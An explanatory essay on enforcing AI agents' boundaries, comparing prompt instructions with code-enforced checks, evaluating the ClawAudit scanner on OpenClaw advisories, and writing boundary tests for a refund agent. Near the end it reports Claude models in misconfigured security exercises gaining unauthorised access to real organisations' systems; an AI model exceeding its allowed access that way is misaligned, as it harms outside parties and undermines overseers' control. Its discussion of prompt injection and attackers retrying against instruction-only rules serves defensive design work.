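| Application code | Claude Code's blocklist and hooks, Codex rules, Gemini CLI's policy file, Copilot CLI's permission flags | Code refuses any call that reaches the check and breaks the rule |
| A second model | Some of the guardrails in CrewAI | The outcome depends on the second model's judgement |
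| The model's own compliance | `CLAUDE.md`, Cursor's rules files, Devin's planning instructions | Nothing else stops it |

Claude Code appears in three of the four rows, so a reviewer can't judge how strong a control is from the product name in a boundary record. A team that doesn't want its coding agent to contact outside servers could write that in `CLAUDE.md`, put common download commands on the blocklist, or have the operating system cut off the network. The blocklist stops only the commands it lists, while the operating system can restrict every program the agent starts.

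Wang and colleagues also found that the strength of a control tends to depend on who writes it. Ordinary users mostly write rules in plain language, and those rules usually depend on the model to follow them. Developers and administrators can write configuration files or code that the software enforces. Ordinary users, who are the least able to check whether a rule works, therefore tend to have the weakest controls. Learning to use the stronger ones wouldn't always help them, because Claude Code has no complete built-in control for most of the security rules that Yan collected.

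### What instructions can do that code can't

A list in the prompt cut forbidden calls from 66.0% to 4.0% for one of the models Uppala tested, and most of the models Leong tested obeyed an explicit ban on deletion in every trial. Wang and colleagues' claim that relying on the model to follow a policy is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave" is therefore too harsh, at least as a description of how often models comply.

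System prompts may also help against much more serious behaviour. Lee and Lee cite OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, which found that the system prompt and the software around a production model can together cut its measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That figure doesn't separate the prompt's effect from the software's. Lee and Lee also point out that such measures only lower the rate of this behaviour.

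Instructions can also express rules that a policy language can't. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all temporary files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the project uses them. The shop might want its agent to refund only customers with a genuine complaint, or to pass a distressed customer to a person, but no field in a refund request records whether the complaint is genuine or the customer is distressed.

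The usual alternative is to have a person decide each time. But a single coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and Wang and colleagues expect people to start clicking "OK" without reading them, as they did with browser security warnings. An instruction that works most of the time could leave people with fewer, more important decisions.

Enforcement outside the model is also weakest here. Leong's checks couldn't detect an unwanted deletion inside the permitted folder, and Lee and Lee's gateway couldn't detect a secret in free text. An instruction might prevent some of these cases, and the enforced limit keeps the damage small when the instruction fails.

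### Which boundaries can rest on an instruction

A team can reasonably rely on an instruction to enforce a boundary if it can tolerate the agent breaking that boundary occasionally, usually because the harm is small, easily undone, or limited by code elsewhere. A low failure rate isn't enough if someone gains from causing a failure, because that person can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts.

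| Rule for the support agent | Can it rest on an instruction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reply politely | Yes | A rude reply does little harm, and staff can apologise |
| Refund only genuine complaints | Yes, with the $50 limit in code | Code can't judge the complaint, but it can cap the loss |
| Refund at most $50 per ticket without approval | No | Customers gain from breaking it, and code can enforce it |
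| Read only this customer's orders | No | The shop can't undo a disclosure, and code can enforce it |

Some rules fit neither answer, because a mistake would be serious and no code can recognise one. For instance, the shop might want its agent to send customers safety advice about faulty electrical goods, but only if the advice is correct. A person should approve each message the agent drafts, or the shop should not give the agent that task.

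The boundary record should make clear when a rule has no enforcement point. Listing the prompt file as the enforcement point would suggest that the file can block something. The record below covers the rule about genuine complaints, and its test results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Refund only if the ticket describes a real problem with the order |
| Enforcement point | None. Instruction to the model only, in `support_prompt.md` |
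| Most harm if the model ignores it | $50 per ticket, enforced by `authorise_refund()` |
| Test | 200 invented tickets, half without a real problem; the agent wrongly refunded 7 of those 100 |
| Versions tested | Name and version of the model, version of the prompt, list of tools, and date |
| Test again when | Any of these changes, and every month in case the provider changes the model without renaming it |

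The test field gives a rate rather than a single result because the model may follow a rule on one ticket and break it on the next. The test runs monthly because two versions of a model with the same name can differ, as Leong found with GPT-4.1.

The shop can keep the $50 limit in the prompt after adding it to the code. The model will then request fewer refunds that the runtime has to refuse, and it can tell customers what to expect. The refund record should list the limit in the prompt as a copy of the rule in `authorise_refund()`, so that anyone who raises the limit knows to change both.

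## Whether automated checks can find boundaries the code fails to enforce

The shop has put its refund limit in code, but that code still checks each request separately, and the retry worker bypasses it. Comparing the design with the code on every change is practical only if automated checks find faults like these without raising too many false alarms. The evidence so far is mixed. One scanner built for agent code found two-thirds to three-quarters of the known flaws in one agent, but only 6 of 50 sampled alarms on the current code were correct. Tests that attempt a forbidden action are more dependable for the rules they cover, but they miss paths that nobody listed.

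### From a data flow diagram to scanning rules

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its user's computer, where it can use files, the command shell, a browser and messaging accounts. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns a threat model of OpenClaw into ClawAudit, a set of rules for scanning source code. The paper's data flow diagram shows three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core passes work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts outside systems.

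At each boundary they asked three questions:

- What data that an attacker could control crosses it?
- What privileged operation follows?
- Which component stands between the two?

For the support agent's refund request, the three answers would be the amount in the model's reply, a payment, and `authorise_refund()`. A boundary record contains much the same information, plus the limit, which none of the three questions covers.

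Zhang and colleagues then derived five classes of flaw from the STRIDE categories. They left out denial of service, which mostly shows up only while a program is running, and repudiation, which concerns logs. They split tampering in two because code that cleans text before it enters a prompt does not protect a command that the model produces later. Each class has a question that the agent's code should settle before it acts.

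| Class of flaw | Question for the code | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Is this text safe to put among trusted instructions? | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Is this value safe to pass to whatever will run it? | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | Does the action stay within its sandbox, folder or size limit? | 14 | 12 |
| Network and communication | Is this address, log line or error message safe to send? | 13 | 7 |
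| Authentication and authorisation | May this caller use this function? | 9 | 4 |

Three more Semgrep rules, for web pages, bring that total to 47. Semgrep compares code with patterns, while CodeQL turns code into a database that engineers can query. The researchers wrote both sets of rules by studying security advisories, the public notices that describe a vulnerability and its fix.

Many of the rules look for a missing check. One CodeQL query finds code that builds a file path from a variable with a name like "filename", and flags it if the surrounding function never checks that the path stays inside a permitted folder. The shop could write a similar rule to flag any function that calls the payment service without calling `authorise_refund()`. This rule would catch the retry worker but miss the faulty limit, because the refund tool does call `authorise_refund()`.

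Looking for missing checks suits OpenClaw because it repeats similar checks in many places, and a developer can leave one out or get it wrong in any of them. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) classified 470 advisories in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* and found that OpenClaw mostly decides whom to trust separately in each layer and at each call, with no unified policy. For example, each of its 15 connections to messaging platforms has its own code for deciding which senders to accept.

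Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text the model reads, while 240 concerned the messaging connections and the gateway that links OpenClaw's components. The low count doesn't show that prompt injection is rare. People may have had little reason to report it, because OpenClaw's documented trust model excludes prompt injection that doesn't also get past a boundary (*Auditable Agents*, 2026).

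### Results on known flaws

Zhang and colleagues collected all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they couldn't recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and another 26 because the fix changed no JavaScript or TypeScript that the tools could scan. They wrote their rules using the 229 remaining advisories from before 1 April. They collected the 217 later ones only after finishing the rules, and tested on them once.

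| Tool | Earlier advisories detected | Later advisories detected |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep's standard rules | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL's standard security queries | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 79.0% | 75.1% |

The rules did about as well on the later advisories as on the earlier ones, so they were not just fitted to those. Standard rules did badly because their developers wrote them mainly for ordinary web applications, which don't build prompts or load skills. Zhang and colleagues expect many of their rules to work on other agents but tested them only on OpenClaw.

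The improvement was largest where unsafe code has a recognisable pattern. Semgrep's standard rules found none of 15 flaws in which a program follows a file link without checking where it leads, while ClawAudit found 13. ClawAudit's rules did much worse on incomplete blocklists, finding 37.5% with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. An incomplete list looks like any other list, so a scanner can't recognise the omission unless someone has specified what the list should contain. Likewise, a scanner can't tell that the shop's refund limit is missing from the code unless someone has specified the limit.

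### Why high recall does not make a usable alarm

A scanner could reach 100% recall by flagging every file, so the figure means little without precision, the share of alarms that are right.

ClawAudit's recall also depends on a generous definition of detection. For each advisory, the researchers scanned only the files the fix changed and counted the flaw as detected if a rule raised any alarm in one of them. They did this because a fix often moves code around, so requiring an exact match would miss good alarms nearby. But the alarm could be unrelated to the flaw. Semgrep with ClawAudit raised about one alarm for every five files on the current version of OpenClaw, so if a fix touched several files, one of them could easily have an alarm by chance. The benchmark doesn't run the rules on files from ordinary changes, which would have shown how often this happens.

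Zhang and colleagues scanned the whole current version, which has 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Outside test files, Semgrep with ClawAudit raised 3,473 alarms and CodeQL with ClawAudit raised 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 alarms from each set and judged three in each sample correct, a precision of 12%. An alarm counted as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule described, whether or not the reviewer could show that anyone could exploit it.

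With only 50 alarms sampled, the 95% confidence interval for the share of alarms that are correct is about 5% to 24%. The true share may well be towards the low end, because the researchers spread their sample across the rules instead of drawing alarms at random. The rules that raised the most alarms had no correct alarms in the sample, and a random sample would include more alarms from those rules.

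At ten minutes per alarm, a developer would need more than 14 weeks of full-time work to check the Semgrep list alone, and would spend most of that time on false alarms.

Low precision is hard to avoid when flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of which lack a necessary check. A scanner that finds 75% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags only 5% of the others would raise 15 correct alarms and 499 false ones, a precision of about 3%. The advisory benchmark does not measure this effect because every item in it contains a flaw.

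A team that scans every change could show developers only the new alarms, but if seven out of eight of those were still false, developers would probably stop reading them. Some queries are also far too slow to run on every change. On the full OpenClaw code, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries hadn't finished after four hours, while ClawAudit's own queries took seconds to minutes.

All six correct alarms came from different, narrowly written rules. One looks for a sandbox that is off by default, and another for an authorisation function that allows access by default. A team could run only narrow rules like these on every change and keep the broad ones for occasional specialist audits.

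### Ways to reduce false alarms

A written trust model can show that many alarms concern intended behavior. *Auditable Agents* describes a scan of OpenClaw with another tool, agent-audit, which produced 680 findings. Software classified 615 (90.4%) as likely false positives, mostly because they concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. The paper lists 31 of the other 65 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. The shop could likewise record that its lookup tool may read delivery notes, so nobody has to investigate that alarm again. But an automatic filter can also discard real flaws, especially if the trust model is too permissive.

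Another option is to check each alarm before reporting it. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) examines skills with fixed rules and, optionally, a language model that reads the instructions. A validation step then compares each possible finding with the source. On labelled skills, validation cut the share of harmless skills flagged from 33.5% to 4.6%, while the scanner still found 96.0% of the bad ones.

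The scanner also had high precision on public skills. Gandhi and colleagues ran it on 1,587 skills from 75 popular repositories, and three analysts confirmed 53 of its 59 findings, or about 90%. That is far better than ClawAudit's 12%, but a skill is much smaller than OpenClaw and usually easier to read in full. Nobody knows how many flaws the scanner missed in those repositories.

### Tests that attempt the forbidden action

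A test avoids most false alarms because it checks a specific rule. Someone writes a program that tries to do what a boundary record forbids, then checks that the system refuses. In a column for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the agent-security company Pillar Security, recommends running such tests before an agent gets access to sensitive systems, and again whenever its models, tools, integrations or permissions change materially.

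The support agent's refund record already describes the test it needs, two $30 refunds on one ticket. In Python, with amounts in cents, it might look like this:

```python
def test_refunds_on_one_ticket_stay_within_50_dollars(runtime, payments):
    ticket = runtime.open_ticket()

    first = runtime.handle_tool_call(
        ticket, "refund", order=ticket.order, cents=3000)
    second = runtime.handle_tool_call(
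        ticket, "refund", order=ticket.order, cents=3000)

    assert first.allowed
    assert not second.allowed
    assert payments.total_paid(ticket) == 3000
```

Here `payments` replaces the real payment service and only counts the money. The test makes both refund requests itself, in place of a model, so it doesn't depend on what a real model would do and gives the same result each time. It is also fast enough to run on every change.

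The last three lines catch different mistakes.

| Version of the code | First request | Second request | Total paid | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the ticket's total | Allowed | Refused | $30 | Pass |
| Limits each request separately | Allowed | Allowed | $60 | Fail |
| Refuses every refund | Refused | Refused | $0 | Fail |
| Pays first and checks afterwards | Allowed | Refused | $60 | Fail |

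The test sends its requests through the function that handles the model's tool calls. If it called `authorise_refund()` directly, it could show that that function works but not that the runtime calls it.

The shop also needs tests for the record's entries on failed checks and timeouts, and for refunds of exactly $50 and $50.01. Two simultaneous requests are harder to test because faulty code may pass by luck. The test can pause the code between reading the total and updating it, so that the two requests always overlap.

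Gandhi and colleagues used a similar method to check repairs to skills. After each repair, they replayed the attack three times and checked that the skill still did its proper job, because a repair that disables the skill would also stop the attack. Of 55 repairs, 47 stopped the attack every time without breaking the legitimate task, and six worked partially. They couldn't test the other two because their sandbox prevented installation.

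Tests miss paths that nobody listed. The refund test would pass once a developer corrected the limit, even if the retry worker still sent money without approval. To find such paths, the shop could make its stand-in payment service reject any payment without an approval number from `authorise_refund()`, and use that service in every test. The retry worker would then fail the first time any test made a refund time out.

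### Configuration as part of the implementation

A program can pass all its tests and still enforce none of its boundaries in production if the settings there differ from those used in the tests. Settings are as much a part of the implementation as `refunds.py`, because they determine whether the sandbox is on, whether the agent can reach the internet, which database account it uses and which programs hold the payment key.

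Source code scans tend to leave out settings. Zhang and colleagues couldn't scan 26 advisories, whose fixes changed only documentation, lists of software versions or configuration files. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw didn't enforce its sandbox's isolation itself, so its strength depended on how the user had configured the underlying container software.

Advisories also contain little about mistakes users make when setting up an agent. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) studies 180 security issues from OpenClaw's code repository and 162 Reddit posts about its security. One post described an installation with an exposed gateway, sandboxing turned off, passwords stored as plain text and too little logging. Akhond and colleagues treat the posts as reports of concerns, not confirmed vulnerabilities, so the posts can't show how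 common such installations are.

A mistaken setting can have serious consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security exercises in which Claude models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left access open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident with the same misconfiguration. It had earlier viewed the incidents as mainly operational failures, but now attributes them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It still believes isolating the exercises as intended would have prevented all four.

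Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the configuration as its only layer of defence. The company now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and tells them to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

That distinction is useful in a boundary record too. "The agent has no internet access" sounds like a checked fact, even if it was true only when the author wrote it. Writing "The agent must not reach the internet" instead makes it a requirement, and the record can list the test that confirms it and when that test last passed.

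The shop should run some of its tests against the live system, with the real settings. At start-up, a program could use the agent's own database account to try to change a dummy order, and then try to contact an outside address that the shop owns. If either attempt succeeds, the agent doesn't start. The targets have to be harmless, because a test that finds a missing boundary will carry out the forbidden action. The boundary record should also list the settings version with the code version, since an administrator can remove a boundary without changing any code.

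### What each method can detect

Reflexion models, which compare connections, can find different faults from the methods described here. The table compares four methods on six possible faults in the support agent. Its entries are inferences from how the methods work, because none of these studies ran all four on the same agent.

| Fault | Comparing connections with the design | Scanning with rules | Reading by a language model | Testing the boundary |
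|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retry worker pays without approval | Yes, if the mapping covers its file | Yes, with a rule written for this shop | Perhaps, if it sees the file and the written rule | Only if a test triggers a retry |
| The limit applies to each request | No | No | Perhaps, if it sees the written rule | Yes |
| Nobody built the planned audit log | Yes | Only with a rule written for it | Perhaps, if it sees the design | Yes, if a test looks for the log entry |
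| A file path lacks a safety check | No | Often, with many false alarms | Perhaps | Only if someone wrote a test for it |
| A tool's description promises an approval step that the code lacks | No | No | Usually | Yes, if the test withholds approval |
| The live system runs with the sandbox off | No | Only if the scan covers its settings | Only if it sees those settings | Yes, if the test runs on the live system |

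The "usually" entry for tool descriptions is based on DCIChecker's results on MCP servers. There is less evidence on whether a model can compare code with a rule such as the $50 limit, so most entries in that column are guesses.

If the shop could use only two methods, it should probably test the rules it has written down and compare connections to find paths it has forgotten. A few narrow scanning rules would take little work to add.

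### A benchmark for written boundaries

No existing test set can replace those guesses with measurements. The OpenClaw advisories come with flawed code but no written boundaries, and Gandhi and colleagues point out that the labelled collections of skills contain mostly deliberate attacks. Shi and colleagues' test set compares code with a tool's description, not with rules an agent's owners have chosen.

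A better benchmark would contain several real agents, a record for each of their boundaries, and labelled mismatches between the records and the code. Researchers could reuse the past permission errors and independently written records from the proposed experiment with reviewers. For each flaw, the benchmark would include the code from just before and just after the fix. A check would get no credit for raising the same alarm on both versions, which would solve the problem with counting any alarm in a changed file.

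The collection would also need:

- checks that exist but enforce the wrong rule, as well as missing ones
- faults in the settings of a running system
- several months of ordinary changes, to show how many false alarms a team would get each week
- flaws that became public after the training of any language model in the test, so that the model can't simply remember the advisory

Researchers should report the share of mismatches the checks find, the false alarms per 100 changes and the running time per change. They would have to label many more alarms than Zhang and colleagues did. If precision were again about 12%, a random sample of 500 alarms would estimate it to within about three percentage points.
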